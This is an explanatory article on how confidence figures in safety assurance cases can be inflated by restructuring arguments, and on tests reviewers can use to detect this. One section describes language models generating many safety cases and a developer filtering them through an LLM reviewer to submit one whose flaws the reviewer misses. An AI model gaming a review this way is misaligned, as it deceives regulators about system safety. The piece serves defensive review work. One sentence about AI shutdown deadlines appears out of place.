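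Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues (2025), in *Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic*, go further and use only "true", "false" and "uncertain". They object that a number doesn't show how it was reached, and that the strength of the knowledge behind it gets lost as the calculation moves up the argument. In their method, a claim at the bottom of the argument counts as true only if the evidence is consistent, representative and trustworthy, or if someone can control the claim as an assumption. Joining uncertain claims with "or" leaves the result uncertain, whether they rest on five copies of the same weak evidence or on five separate weak items. Separate items can help only if the assessor judges them together as one body of evidence and decides that it is strong enough. The assessor then has to consider whether the items are really separate, because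 no formula settles this by default. Hafver and colleagues have not yet tested the method on real cases.

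## How splitting, adding and selecting argument parts raises the figure

Before anyone applies a combination rule, a developer decides how many hazards to list, how finely to divide each claim and which items to connect. These decisions can change the calculated confidence even when the evidence stays the same. Graydon and Holloway looked for implausible results of this kind in their survey for NASA, which they also published as a journal article in 2017.

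They found the twelve methods in fifteen papers by searching the web and research libraries and following references. They tried to reproduce each method's published example, then changed part of it, such as the number of hazards, and checked whether the new result was believable. Where possible, they kept the inventors' weights, rules and ratings so that nobody could blame an odd result on misuse of the method.

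Graydon and Holloway produced counterexamples for nine of the twelve. They could not test the other three. Two had no reproducible worked example, and Graydon and Holloway did not understand the variables in Hobbs and Lloyd's example well enough to vary it.

In six methods, good evidence for one claim could hide missing or contrary evidence about another. In three, the result depended on how finely the analyst had divided the hazards. Three methods had problems of their own. One judged how often a system fails separately from how severe its failures are, so it could not distinguish a system whose frequent failures are trivial from one whose frequent failures are catastrophic. Another scored a list of hazards partly on whether there was information about its authors' competence, so information showing that they were incompetent would still earn full marks on that criterion.

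Graydon and Holloway argue that the inventors of a method have to prove that it works. A counterexample doesn't show that a method usually gives wrong answers, and they don't claim that it does. Most inventors had offered only an example with a plausible result. One group surveyed 21 safety experts after showing them a presentation. Thirteen agreed that the method would lead to more accurate assessments of evidence and eight were neutral, but none of the experts had any data on its accuracy.

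### One bad item among many good ones

The clearest case of hidden evidence uses the Dempster–Shafer method of Ayoub and colleagues. Graydon and Holloway enlarged the published example to 21 hazards. For each of the first 20, a mathematical proof supports the claim that the developer has eliminated the hazard, with a belief of 0.8 for the claim and 0.1 against it. For the last hazard, the evidence is the fault tree analysis and test results from the original example, with a combined belief of 0.815. The method averages these beliefs with equal weights, giving 0.801 for the top claim.

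Suppose that somebody entered the wrong premises into the proof tool for hazard 20, so the proof does not show what it should. Belief that this hazard is under control falls to 0.05, with 0.9 against, but belief in the top claim falls only from 0.801 to 0.765. If instead all the proofs are sound but hazard 21 has the bad operating history described earlier, belief that hazard 21 is under control falls to 0.33, and belief in the top claim falls only to 0.777.

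With 21 equally weighted hazards, the worst possible evidence about one of them can't lower the total by more than about four percentage points. But a single uncontrolled hazard can cause an accident, however well the developer has controlled the other twenty.

The problem can occur even with a short list. One example of a method by Zeng, Lu and Zhong has four safety requirements. When the evidence for all four is excellent, the method assigns 98.8% of the belief in the top claim to the category "very high confidence". When the evidence for one of the four is very poor, it still assigns 97.3% to that category.

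An example from Duan and colleagues uses a different rule, OR, to combine two subclaims. Its top claim is that the developer of an airport X-ray machine has eliminated all causes of excess radiation. The subclaims are that the software works as intended and that a timer interlock works correctly. Graydon and Holloway supposed that a strong proof supported the software claim but an equally strong test result contradicted it. Belief in the software claim fell from 0.70 to 0.49, but because of the OR rule, belief in the top claim fell only from 0.94 to 0.90.

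The top claim in the example is that every cause is gone, so it needs both subclaims, and multiplying the two beliefs gives about 0.40 instead of 0.90. OR might be right for a claim that nobody will receive an overdose, since the interlock could cut off the beam when the software fails. The authors had no product to release, so using OR instead of AND looks like an honest mistake. The same change turned the deadlines for shutting down an AI system into three legs.

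Adding weak evidence can also make belief in a claim exceed disbelief. When Graydon and Holloway added a code inspection that found no problems, with a belief of only 0.6, the software claim went from an even split to 0.51 for and 0.47 against. They worry that an analyst will use such a result to justify not investigating the failed test. Normal safety practice is to find out why a test failed before deciding to overlook the failure.

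### Dividing one subclaim into ten

Yamamoto's method rates evidence from −2, "strongly unsatisfied", to 2, "strongly satisfied", and takes weighted averages. Graydon and Holloway applied it to a system with ten hazards. Nine have ratings of 2. The only evidence on the tenth is the responsible engineer's opinion that it probably isn't under control, so it gets −1. The ten ratings average 1.7. Averaging this with a 2 for the claim that the developer has identified all significant hazards gives 1.85 for the system, close to the top of the scale.

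If the developer describes the nine well-controlled hazards as one broad hazard, the average over the hazards falls to 0.5 and the system's rating falls to 1.25, even though the system and the evidence have not changed.

Bloomfield and Rushby restate the problem with confidence figures. Two subclaims at 95% and 50% have an average of 72.5%. If the developer replaces the stronger one with ten smaller subclaims, each also at 95%, the average becomes

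(10 × 0.95 + 0.5) ÷ 11 = 90.9%.

The figure rises only because every box gets an equal weight, which cuts the weak subclaim's weight from one half to one eleventh. If the original 95% subclaim covered half the risk, its ten pieces together still cover half, so each should have a weight of 5%, and the average stays at 72.5%. But Graydon and Holloway found that every published example with weights for hazards used equal weights, and the papers gave no other guidance on choosing them.

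They also report a larger effect from regrouping, but it rests on an arithmetic error. When they merged 19 of the 21 hazards in the Ayoub example into one, they printed a belief of 0.079 in the top claim, down from 0.765, and concluded that the method would accept one version and reject the other. The 0.079 seems to come from dividing by 21 when only three hazards were left. Dividing by three gives 0.555. That is still a large drop for a change of wording, but it does not show that the method would reject the merged version, because Ayoub and colleagues had rejected an argument for having too much uncommitted belief, and here that is only about 0.07.

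A product rule reverses the incentive, so a developer gains by merging hazards. Cyra and Górski's method multiplies beliefs when a claim needs all its premises. In one of Graydon and Holloway's variants, the assessor had at least "high confidence" that the developer had dealt with each of twenty hazards, but the method gave only "very low confidence" in the system. Twenty hazards at 99% each give a product of 82%, while merging them into four broad hazards at 99% each gives 96%. The broad hazards should get less than 99%, because it is harder to be sure of five things than of one. If the doubts are independent, each should get about 95%, and the product is 82% again.

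### A hazard list that hardly matters

In Zhao and colleagues' example, the claim is that a system is safe because the developer has eliminated two hazards. The assessor is 90% confident that both are gone and 85% confident that the list of hazards is complete. The Bayesian network in the example gives 89.5% confidence that the system is safe.

Graydon and Holloway lowered the confidence that the hazard list was complete from 99.9% to 0.1% and left the other inputs unchanged. The calculated confidence in safety fell only from 90.0% to 86.4%. (Bloomfield and Rushby give the lower input as 0.01%, but the printed result fits 0.1%.) Someone who is almost certain that the list is missing hazards should not be 86% confident that the system is safe.

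The three results all fit a simple formula:

confidence = 0.9 × (1 − 0.04 × doubt about the list).

So even certainty that the list is incomplete removes only 4% of the confidence. That limit comes from a probability table that the inventors called "very arbitrary". A developer guided by this network would have little reason to look for more hazards, since the search could add at most 3.6 points, while removing the last doubt about the two known hazards would add nearly ten.

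Bloomfield and Rushby's own method treats the completeness of the list as a sideclaim and multiplies by the confidence that the list is complete. The result is 76.5% when that confidence is 85%, 89.9% when it is 99.9%, and almost zero when it is 0.1%. These answers are much more sensible, and on this example their reply to the critique succeeds. They attribute the problem to the use of one generic network for every argument.

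### Whether a careful assessor would prevent this

Bloomfield and Rushby call the splitting example contrived. They say averaging is for arguments that divide naturally, so the choice of subclaims is unlikely to be arbitrary. Where there is some freedom in that choice, they say, smaller pieces will get lower confidence. They give the example of a test campaign divided into ten parts, each of which deserves less confidence than the whole.

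Splitting a test campaign into ten equal parts does not raise the calculated confidence if the assessor enters only the confidence that each part's tests support. About 4,600 tests without failure support 99% confidence that a system fails on fewer than one demand in 1,000, which leaves 1% doubt. A tenth of those tests supports only 37% confidence, which leaves 63% doubt. Multiplying the ten 63% doubts together gives about 1% again.

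The reply doesn't work when the developer divides the claim as well as the evidence. An assessor who is 95% confident that a broad hazard is under control must be at least 95% confident about each of the narrower hazards inside it, because the broad claim can't be true unless all the narrow ones are. To keep the average at 72.5% after the split, the assessor would have to lower confidence in each of the ten narrow claims from 95% to about 75%. There would be no honest reason to do that, so the right correction is to the weights.

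Their other defence is the logical review before any calculation. Reviewers would catch the 50% subclaim and the failed test, but probably not a subclaim that is merely weaker than the rest. Suppose reviewers accept one at 80%. Averaging it with one at 95% gives 87.5%, and splitting the stronger subclaim into ten, each still at 95%, raises the average to 93.6%. This cuts the doubt by about half, even though the reviewers have accepted nothing unreasonable.

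Bloomfield and Rushby partly concede this, writing that most methods, including their own, are "not particularly sensitive to the degree of confidence in one subclaim among many", and that a logical review cannot show that one accepted claim is less certain than another. They expect the probabilistic assessment to reveal weak subclaims. It can if reviewers read the separate figures, but one weak subclaim is hard to notice in an average over many. They also suggest calculating the product and the sum of doubts as a supplement, because a weak subclaim lowers both sharply.

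All of this depends on the assessor adjusting the inputs whenever the structure changes. It is reasonable to expect that from an outsider with no stake in the result, but if the developer supplies the inputs, nothing in the method prevents them from entering 95% for each of ten inputs.

### Choosing the best of several structures

Even without these errors, a developer can get an inflated figure by trying several reasonable argument structures and reporting the highest result. Two competent engineers will divide the same argument differently and get different results. Graydon and Holloway wanted researchers to measure this difference by having different people build arguments for the same system and comparing the calculated confidence.

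Without such measurements, any estimate of the effect's size depends on assumptions. Suppose the evidence supports 90% confidence, and argument structures built in good faith give figures scattered around that value. The scatter is easiest to describe in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds. Confidence of 90% means odds of 9 to 1, or log-odds of about 2.2. Assume that the log-odds follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one, so that about two thirds of structures give between 77% and 96%, and that each new structure is an independent draw from that curve.

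The highest of five draws from a bell curve averages 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of twenty averages 1.87. Adding these to 2.2 and converting back gives the figures below. The last column is the chance that at least one structure reaches a release threshold of 95%.

| Structures tried | Confidence reported | Doubt reported | Chance of reaching 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 10% | 23% |
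| 2 | 94.1% | 5.9% | 40% |
| 5 | 96.6% | 3.4% | 72% |
| 10 | 97.7% | 2.3% | 92% |
| 20 | 98.3% | 1.7% | 99% |

A developer who tries five argument structures and selects the one with the highest calculated confidence understates the doubt by a factor of three. With twenty structures, the factor is six. Each structure is defensible by itself, so a reviewer who sees only the selected one will find nothing wrong with it.

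The assumption of independent draws makes the effect too large, because one team's structures will resemble each other. If their log-odds have a correlation of 0.5, five tries give 95.3% and twenty give 97.1%. Less scatter also reduces the effect. With independent draws and a standard deviation of a half, the figures are 94.2% and 95.8%. A standard deviation of one is small compared with the range across the seven combination rules compared earlier, which gave figures from 55% to 99.7% for the same three inputs, a spread of more than five units of log-odds. That range overstates the scatter among honest structures, though, because not all of those rules would be honest choices for one argument.

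This kind of selection can happen without bad intentions. A team that needs 95% will probably stop if it gets 96%, but if it gets 88% it will probably go back over the argument and correct places where it was too pessimistic. The team might sincerely believe that it was only fixing mistakes, even though it looked only for mistakes that made the figure too low. Under the assumptions in the table, a team that keeps revising until it passes will need between four and five structures on average.

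### Changes that need no new evidence

A developer who wants to reach a threshold has several options. The figures in the next table come from examples in this section and earlier ones.

| Change | Example | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relabelling | Draw three required subclaims as separate legs | 22% | 96% |
| Splitting | Divide one strong subclaim into ten with equal weights | 72.5% | 90.9% |
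| Duplicating | Enter one report five times | 60% | 99% |
| Omitting a link | Leave out the test set-up that five results share | 75.3% | 99.6% |
| Raising the independence sideclaim | Enter 99% instead of 90% | 89.5% | 98.5% |

None of the five requires new evidence. Adding another leg usually does, although an old report that weakly supports the claim may be enough. Leaving out contrary evidence also raises the figure. In the Ayoub example, removing the bad operating history raises belief about hazard 21 from 0.33 back to 0.815.

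Most of these changes are sometimes correct. Somebody may have drawn two methods as both required when either one is enough, and a developer who has checked which past faults each method missed may have good reason to be more confident that the methods are independent. Entering one report five times as separate evidence is never correct, though it can happen by accident.

Omission can be hard to spot because a diagram has several places where a developer can put a doubt and the confidence calculation will leave it out. Many developers draw safety arguments in Goal Structuring Notation, which has one kind of box for claims and another for context, such as a description of the system. In the X-ray example, the statement that the developer has identified all causes of excess radiation is in a context box, so nobody has to give it a confidence figure. Graydon and Holloway point out that it is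 a claim and belongs with the other claims. If an assessor were 85% sure of it and multiplied the existing figure by 0.85, belief in the top claim would fall from 0.94 to 0.80.

### Whether developers choose structures for their scores

The counterexamples show that these changes can raise the figure, and release thresholds would give developers a reason to make them, but neither is evidence that anyone has done so. Graydon and Holloway tested the methods on invented variants and did not study what real developers do. Few people have had the opportunity, since hardly any of the practitioners whom Diemert and colleagues interviewed had calculated confidence for a real system. Such changes would also be hard to detect, because companies usually keep their safety cases confidential and a finished case wouldn't contain the structures that its developers rejected.

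Hobbs and Lloyd, quoted by Graydon and Holloway, say that when an analyst first runs the calculation, probably "the final result will not be to the liking of the analyst" because it is too low. They recommend a sensitivity calculation to find where a change would have the most effect for the least cost. This is good advice for someone deciding which extra tests to run. But a developer could also use the same calculation to find which link to leave out or which input to raise, and Hobbs and Lloyd already expect analysts to try again when they dislike the answer.

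There is better evidence for the attitude behind such behaviour. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review of the Nimrod accident, published in 2009, found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe, and that the work became largely a paperwork exercise. This is evidence of confirmation bias with fatal results, but not of anyone adjusting an argument's structure to raise a calculated figure, which was not the issue in that case.

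Engineers have also recognised that arguments collect unnecessary parts. In *A New Approach to creating Clear Safety Arguments*, Knight, Graydon and colleagues (2010) proposed separating the argument that a system is safe from the argument for having confidence in it, partly to avoid "superfluous arguments and evidence". They were concerned with clarity, but unnecessary parts become a more serious problem when each one also raises a score.

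Risk figures may do harm even when nobody manipulates them. Miller (2018), in *Quantifying Risk and How It All Goes Wrong*, argues from a twenty-year study that risk predictions distort people's understanding and draw effort away from well-reasoned arguments. This is a safety consultant's own view, and it concerns calculated risk rather than confidence in an argument, so it supports the worry about risk figures more than the worry about confidence figures.

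An experiment could test whether a release threshold changes how engineers structure their arguments. Researchers could give two groups of engineers the same evidence and method, tell only one group that release requires 95% confidence, and compare the resulting structures and figures. If the group with the threshold drew more legs and fewer shared causes, that would be good evidence that the threshold affected their structures, whether or not the engineers noticed.

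### Safety cases written by language models

Trying twenty structures used to take a long time. Diemert and Weber estimated that putting numbers on one large case would take 13 to 26 hours, so twenty separate attempts would take at least 260 hours, although a team that reused its figures for the evidence would need less. A language model could draft twenty arguments from the same documents in much less time, and a program could score them all.

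*Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) describes a 2023 study in which GPT-4 had moderate success at producing safety cases in Goal Structuring Notation. It also reports that existing work focuses on generating fragments of cases and does not systematically evaluate their quality.

According to *Evaluating Assurance Cases as Text-Attributed Graphs for Structure and Provenance Analysis* (2026), automatically generated arguments may have a valid-looking structure but lack logical coherence or omit critical links to evidence. A combination rule uses only the structure and the numbers, so it would give an incoherent argument the same confidence figure as a coherent one with the same structure and numbers. If the argument also omits a link between two items that share a weakness, most of the rules discussed here will treat the items as independent.

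The same work treats safety cases as graphs and uses a program to predict missing links and to distinguish cases written by people from those written by language models. Predicting links could help a reviewer, but only with links between parts of the argument. Finding an unrecorded common cause, such as a single laboratory that produced two reports, would require information from outside the graph.

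Automatic review could make selection worse. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) explores using language models to review safety cases. A developer with private access to such a reviewer could generate many argument structures, discard those it criticises, and submit the one with the highest confidence among the rest. That process would favour arguments whose flaws the reviewer misses. If the regulator then uses the same model, or one that makes similar mistakes, its approval would add little assurance, because the developer has already removed the cases it would have rejected.

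## How a reviewer can test whether the structure was chosen for its figure

A reviewer usually sees only the finished argument and its figure, not the structures the developer tried and rejected. But the reviewer can keep the evidence fixed, change the structure and see how much the figure changes. Nobody seems to have published a full procedure for this. The steps in the table start with the one that takes the least effort, and the literature supports some steps much better than others.

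| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| 1. Recalculate without independence | Bloomfield and Rushby recommend trying different assumptions about dependence |
| 2. Find the dependence that would break the case | An inference, using a standard formula from probability |
| 3. Trace what the items of evidence share | Hobbs and colleagues tried this on one safety case; attaching probabilities to the result is an inference |
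| 4. Merge, duplicate and remove items | Graydon and Holloway made similar changes to test methods; using them on a single case is an inference |
| 5. Read the history and ask a second team for a structure | Researchers have proposed both, but not as a test for a chosen figure |

### Recalculating without independence

The reviewer keeps the confidence in each item of evidence the same and replaces every assumption of independence with the Fréchet bounds, the limits that hold for any dependence. The reviewer then works up the argument, calculating each lower limit from the lower limits beneath it and each upper limit from the upper limits beneath it.

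Suppose a system is safe only if the developer has controlled two hazards. Two legs at 95% and 90% support the claim about the first hazard, and two legs at 90% each support the claim about the second. Multiplying the doubts within each pair gives 99.5% confidence for the first claim and 99% for the second, and multiplying these gives 98.5% for the system. Without assuming independence, confidence is at least 95% for the first claim and at least 90% for the second, so confidence in both together lies between 85% and 100%. The reviewer should report this whole range, because the doubt could be as high as 15%, ten times what the developer calculated.

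The case passes if the lower limit is above the release threshold and fails if the upper limit is below it, whatever the dependence between the items. For most cases built from strong legs, the threshold will lie between the two limits, and the decision will then depend on an assumption about dependence that the developer has to defend.

The lower bound from the sum of doubts is the one figure that holds however the claims depend on each other. Barrett and colleagues wrongly say in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* that it assumes independent claims, and a reviewer who believed this might discard it.

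Calculating the range doesn't check the developer's inputs. If testing deserves only 80% confidence and the developer entered 95%, both limits may be too high.

### Finding the dependence that would break the case

A range from 95% to 100% doesn't help much when the threshold is 99%. The reviewer can then ask how much dependence would push the figure below 99%, and whether anyone could rule that much out.

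Write d₁ and d₂ for the doubts left by two legs, and ρ for the correlation between them, which is zero if they are independent. The probability that both legs fail is

d₁d₂ + ρ√(d₁(1 − d₁)d₂(1 − d₂)).

If the threshold allows a doubt of t, the case breaks when this expression exceeds t. The break-even correlation is therefore

ρ = (t − d₁d₂) ÷ √(d₁(1 − d₁)d₂(1 − d₂)).

For testing at 95%, static analysis at 90% and a threshold of 99%, this gives

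(0.01 − 0.005) ÷ √(0.05 × 0.95 × 0.10 × 0.90) = 0.076.

So a correlation of about 0.08 is enough. The highest possible correlation between these two legs is 0.69, which occurs when the 5% doubt lies entirely within the 10% doubt. It can't reach 1 because the two doubts differ in size.

Few people can intuitively judge correlations between doubts, so the reviewer can rephrase the question. If testing has failed, how likely is it that static analysis has failed too? If the two are independent, the probability is 10%. The case misses its target if the probability is more than t ÷ d₁, or 20%.

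| Legs | Threshold | Figure if independent | Break-even correlation | Chance that the second leg fails if the first has: assumed | The same, at break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% and 90% | 99% | 99.5% | 0.08 | 10% | 20% |
| 95% and 90% | 98% | 99.5% | 0.23 | 10% | 40% |
| 80% and 80% | 95% | 96% | 0.06 | 20% | 25% |
| 99% and 99% | 99.9% | 99.99% | 0.09 | 1% | 10% |
| 99% and 99% | 99.5% | 99.99% | 0.49 | 1% | 50% |

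In the fourth row, the calculated doubt is a tenth of what the threshold allows, but a correlation of 0.09 would raise it to the threshold.

A developer could offer a record of past faults as evidence that the correlation is lower than this. But with 100 faults, the measured correlation has a standard error of about 0.1, which is too large to distinguish 0.08 from zero. Doing so reliably would take roughly 700 faults. Even then, the rate at which two methods missed the same old faults is only a proxy for the correlation between two doubts about a new system. The correlation is easier to measure for AI graders, because a developer can give them thousands of questions. When two graders have the same error rate, the error consistency that Goel and colleagues describe equals this correlation.

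The reviewer can also look for a single shared flaw that would defeat both legs. If the total doubt stays at 5% in one leg and 10% in the other, a shared flaw with a 0.6% chance of being present lowers the calculated confidence from 99.5% to 99%. If a flaw shared by all the legs has a chance of just over 1%, confidence falls below 99% however many legs there are.

### Tracing what the evidence shares

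To find such flaws, the reviewer traces each item of evidence back to the specification, data, tools, models, people and assumptions it depends on. Anything that two items both depend on is a possible common cause.

In an invented example, a controller unlocks a train's doors when the speed sensor reads zero, and the claim is that the doors never open while the train is moving. The developer supports the claim with four argument legs, each with 90% confidence. Multiplying the four 10% doubts gives 0.01%, so the calculated confidence is 99.99%.

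| Ancestor | Simulator tests | Formal proof | Outside code review | Service record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | Version 3 | Version 3 | Version 3 | None |
| Data | Simulated journeys | None | None | Two years of real journeys |
| Tools | Simulator | Proof checker | None | Onboard logger |
| Model of the train | Supplier's model | Supplier's model | None | None |
| Team | Supplier | Supplier | Outside firm | Train operator |
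| Assumption about speed | Sensor is right | Sensor is right | Sensor is right | Sensor is right |

The service record is less independent of the other evidence than it appears. A different organisation collected it from real trains, but the logger takes its speed from the same sensor as the controller. If the sensor reads zero on a moving train, the doors open and the log records a normal stop.

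Suppose the reviewer puts the chance of such a sensor fault at 1%, and the chance of a specification mistake that defeats the first three legs at 2%. Suppose also that each leg's total doubt stays at 10% and that all other causes of failure are independent. The doubt in the claim is then about 1.2%, which is more than 100 times the developer's figure. The case therefore misses a 99% threshold. Adding a fifth leg with the same ancestors as the simulator tests would leave the doubt at 1.2%.

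If the operator had instead measured speed by satellite, the service record would no longer depend on the sensor, and the doubt would fall to about 0.3%. This is a real gain from diversity, and the reviewer can see where it comes from. (The calculation ignores the supplier's team and model, which two of the legs also share, and the double counting of the assessor's starting belief.)

Hobbs and colleagues automated part of this search by labelling evidence with the people and equipment behind it. Their program also looked for documents that nobody had approved, and for one person approving many reports in an unreasonably short time. They suggest that a language model could do the scanning. It would still find only what somebody had recorded, and somebody has to notice that a log file relies on the speed sensor before they can label it that way.

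*Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard form for recording each doubt about a safety case, with a field listing every claim the doubt affects. In one worked example, a drone avoids other aircraft by combining several sensors, and the argument had treated the combination as redundancy. But when individual sensors were miscalibrated, combining them amplified the errors they shared, and the drone was late to take evasive action in two of eight test flights. A table of ancestors with a row for calibration might have led a reviewer to question the redundancy before the test flights.

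No table like this is complete, but the break-even calculation gives a reasonable place to stop. If a flaw matters only when its chance is 0.6% or more, the reviewer can skip any that are clearly less likely, as long as their combined chance also stays below 0.6%.

### Merging, duplicating and removing items

The reviewer can also change the argument in ways that should have a predictable effect. The worrying results in the table come from calculations described earlier.

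| Change | What a sound method should do | A worrying result |
|---|---|---|
| Merge similar items | Give the same figure | Merging ten equal pieces back into one lowers an average from 90.9% to 72.5% |
| Enter one report twice | Give the same figure | Belief rises from 0.6 to 0.84 |
| Remove a leg | Raise the doubt by whatever only that leg could have ruled out | The doubt rises by a fixed factor, whatever the other legs covered |
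| Set a vital item near zero | Bring confidence in any claim that needs it near zero | Near-certainty that the hazard list is incomplete lowers confidence only from 90.0% to 86.4% |
| Add an item with different weaknesses | Lower the doubt | The figure does not move |

After merging items, the reviewer has to reassess the merged item, because reusing the old figure would cause the distortion that the test is meant to detect.

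The last row is there because a method can pass the duplicate test, as the cautious rule does, by counting only the strongest item.

Removing a leg is probably the most informative of these tests. When the legs' doubts are multiplied together, removing a leg with 80% confidence always makes the total doubt five times larger, whether the leg is a careful analysis or an old report the developer already had. The reviewer should ask the developer to name faults that this leg could have revealed and the others would have missed. If the developer can't name any, the leg doesn't justify a fivefold reduction in doubt.

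Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, give a formula that turns this into a number. If C is the claim, E₁ is the evidence already in hand and E₂ is the new item, then

P(C given E₁ and E₂) ÷ P(C given E₁) = P(E₂ given C and E₁) ÷ P(E₂ given E₁).

The left side is the boost from the new item. The boost is largest when the new result would surprise someone who knew only E₁, but not someone who also knew that the claim was true. After a run of successful tests, another success is unsurprising, so they advise looking for a different kind of evidence.

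We can apply the formula to the claim that a program has no unreachable code, in which testing has given 95% confidence. Suppose static analysis gives a clean result for 98% of the programs that really have no unreachable code. To justify 99.5% confidence, it would have to give a clean result for only about 9% of the programs that have unreachable code but passed the tests. If it gave a clean result for half of those programs, confidence should be 97.4%. A developer who reports 99.5% is therefore implicitly assuming the 9% figure, and the reviewer can ask where it comes from.

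Removing a leg can also raise the figure, as it did in one of Littlewood and Wright's models. This isn't necessarily an error, but a reviewer who sees it should find out which assumption the two legs share.

A reviewer can test whether the calculation reflects the argument by setting confidence in a vital item near zero and seeing whether the overall confidence drops. *Confidence in dynamic assurance cases*, graduate research at the University of Victoria, includes sensitivity among the properties it checks in its own language for expressing confidence. Those checks apply to the method, and a reviewer has to repeat them on the case at hand, because a sound method can still give a silly answer when somebody has put a necessary claim in a context box.

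### Reading the history

The tests so far use only the finished case. To learn how the structure was chosen, the reviewer needs the earlier versions. With these, the reviewer can check whether the developer settled on the structure before anyone knew the confidence figures, whether the figure rose without new evidence, and whether the developer calculated figures for other structures that were then dropped.

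Here is an invented log for the testing and static analysis example, with a release threshold of 99%.

| Version | Change | New evidence | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Testing only | Test report | 95.0% |
| 2 | Static analysis added, with 90% confidence that the two are independent | Analysis report | 89.5% |
| 3 | Confidence in independence raised to 99% | None | 98.5% |
| 4 | Independence moved into a context box, where it needs no figure | None | 99.5% |

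After the first version, two changes raised the figure by ten points in total without adding evidence, and the only new evidence lowered it. A reviewer who saw only version 4, with its two respectable legs and clean diagram, would not see how the figure had been raised.

The changes in the log could still have an innocent explanation. Between versions 2 and 3, somebody may have checked which old faults each method had missed and found little overlap. That would be new evidence, and the developer should be able to produce it. An engineer may have made the change in version 4 only because they thought that assumptions belonged in context boxes. Whether or not the changes were innocent, the correction is to put the independence claim back into the calculation, with a figure that somebody can justify.

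Gohar and colleagues reviewed 46 papers and drew up 16 criteria for documenting doubts about a safety case. Among other things, they want developers to record the version in which each doubt was found, who contributed what, and which objections the team considered and rejected, and why. To help a reviewer, a developer could also keep this kind of record for each change to the argument's structure, along with the confidence figure before and after.

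If the log contains several complete structures, the reviewer should ask for the confidence figure calculated from each, not only the figure the developer submitted. The median would be a fairer summary than the highest, provided that the developer made a serious attempt at each structure.

### Asking a second team

Developers can leave things out of a log, so the reviewer may want a structure that the developer had no part in. A second team can build one for comparison from the top claim, the evidence and the combination method, without seeing the first structure, its figure or the threshold. Graydon and Holloway proposed a similar comparison for research.

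A reviewer can learn from one comparison how much the figure depends on structure, but little about the developer's motive. Suppose that all honest structures for a system are equally likely to score high or low. If the developer submitted the first structure it drew up, the second team's figure will be lower half the time. If the developer drew up five and submitted the one with the highest figure, the second team's figure will be lower five times in six. A lower figure from the second team is therefore only weak evidence of selection, because it less than doubles the odds that the developer chose the best of five rather than submitting an honest first attempt.

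A pattern across many cases would be stronger evidence. The chance of second teams getting lower figures in all ten of a developer's cases is about 0.1% if the developer is honest, and 16% if the developer always picked the best of five. Regulators could collect this kind of evidence because they see many cases from the same firms, but a customer reviewing a single product can't.

Even ten lower figures wouldn't prove that the developer chose the structure for its figure. Developers know their systems better than outsiders and may include good evidence that a second team wouldn't know how to use. They may also stop looking for mistakes once the figure is high enough, without noticing. And a developer who plans the structure around the threshold before writing anything down would leave a revision history with no suspicious changes. These tests can show that a figure depends on structure, but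 they seldom show why somebody chose that structure. Only documents about the choice itself, such as a message asking for another leg because the figure is too low, come close to showing the reason.

### Removing doubts one at a time

A regulator can avoid some of these problems by relying less on the figure. *Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence* (Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, 2012) starts from Francis Bacon's idea that confidence in a claim grows as people find reasons to doubt it and eliminate them. The reasons for doubt are called defeaters. The approach is called eliminative induction, and its later form for safety cases is eliminative argumentation.

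In their example, a program has four blocks of code, and the claim is that no block contains an error that makes the program fail every time that block runs. One successful test runs three of the blocks. There are three types of defeater:

- A rebutting defeater would make the claim false. There is one for each block, and the test eliminates three of the four.
- An undermining defeater attacks the evidence. The test oracle may be wrong, the test may have used another version of the program, or the record of which blocks ran may be mistaken. Nobody has eliminated these.
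- An undercutting defeater attacks the inference from the evidence to the claim. There is one, and a short proof eliminates it.

Four of the eight defeaters have been eliminated, which Goodenough and colleagues write as 4/8 and call a Baconian probability. It doesn't mean 50%, and reducing it to 1/2 would be wrong because 1/2 describes a claim with only two known reasons for doubt.

They contrast this with ordinary probability, where confidence is 99.6% before testing and 99.9% afterwards if each block has one chance in 1,000 of containing such an error. The same tests raise the Baconian figure for the rebutting defeaters from 0/4 to 3/4. A favourable starting belief can't produce a high Baconian score, and an assessor can't count that belief again with every leg.

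The method gives no credit for repetition either. If it takes 15,000 successful tests to eliminate a doubt about a claim, another 15,000 don't raise the figure. A defeater shared by two subclaims counts once. Suppose 3 of 4 defeaters have been eliminated for one subclaim and 2 of 3 for the other. Not counting any defeaters of the parent claim itself, the combined figure is 5/7 if the lists don't overlap and 3/4 if the longer list contains the shorter one. The method requires the analyst to look for shared defeaters, but somebody still has to recognize that two defeaters are the same.

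### Objections to counting defeaters

The count still depends on how the analyst structures the argument. The program in the example has two possible paths, and the test follows one of them. An analyst who lists a defeater for each path rather than each block gets 1/2 instead of 3/4, although the test is the same and leaves the same doubt. Goodenough and colleagues conclude that nobody should compare such figures across different arguments. Applying a release threshold to different arguments would make that comparison.

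Graydon (2016), in *Defining Baconian Probability for Use in Assurance Argumentation*, objects to counting defeaters because they differ enormously in importance. In his example, someone could doubt a test report because the engineers might have tested the wrong version of the software, or because random errors in a computer's memory might have corrupted the report while somebody was typing it. Each reason counts as one defeater. He adds that the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen, who formalised Baconian probability, meant it only as a ranking within one class of hypotheses. Cohen put the tests in order of importance, and each test included all those before it, so a higher rank always meant more support. A simple count of defeaters drops both conditions, and Graydon found no study showing that it works without them.

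Splitting doubts can also raise confidence that is calculated from counts. As Graydon describes it, a method by Duan and colleagues treats 8/10 as higher confidence than 4/5, so an analyst who divides every doubt in two gets a better result for the same knowledge. Adding trivial defeaters is even easier. With one serious defeater open and three trivial ones closed, the score is 3/4. If the analyst thinks of sixteen more trivial defeaters and closes them all, the score rises to 19/20 with the serious one still open.

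In later work, Goodenough and colleagues advise readers to look at the remaining doubts rather than the fraction. Padding then doesn't help, because the serious defeater is still on the list. But an analyst can shorten that list by merging open doubts or never writing them down. Gohar and colleagues call such tactics "defeater hacking" and say the risk remains even with their standard form. They also found that several defeaters in the literature amounted to little more than "Unless it doesn't work", which nobody could eliminate or act on.

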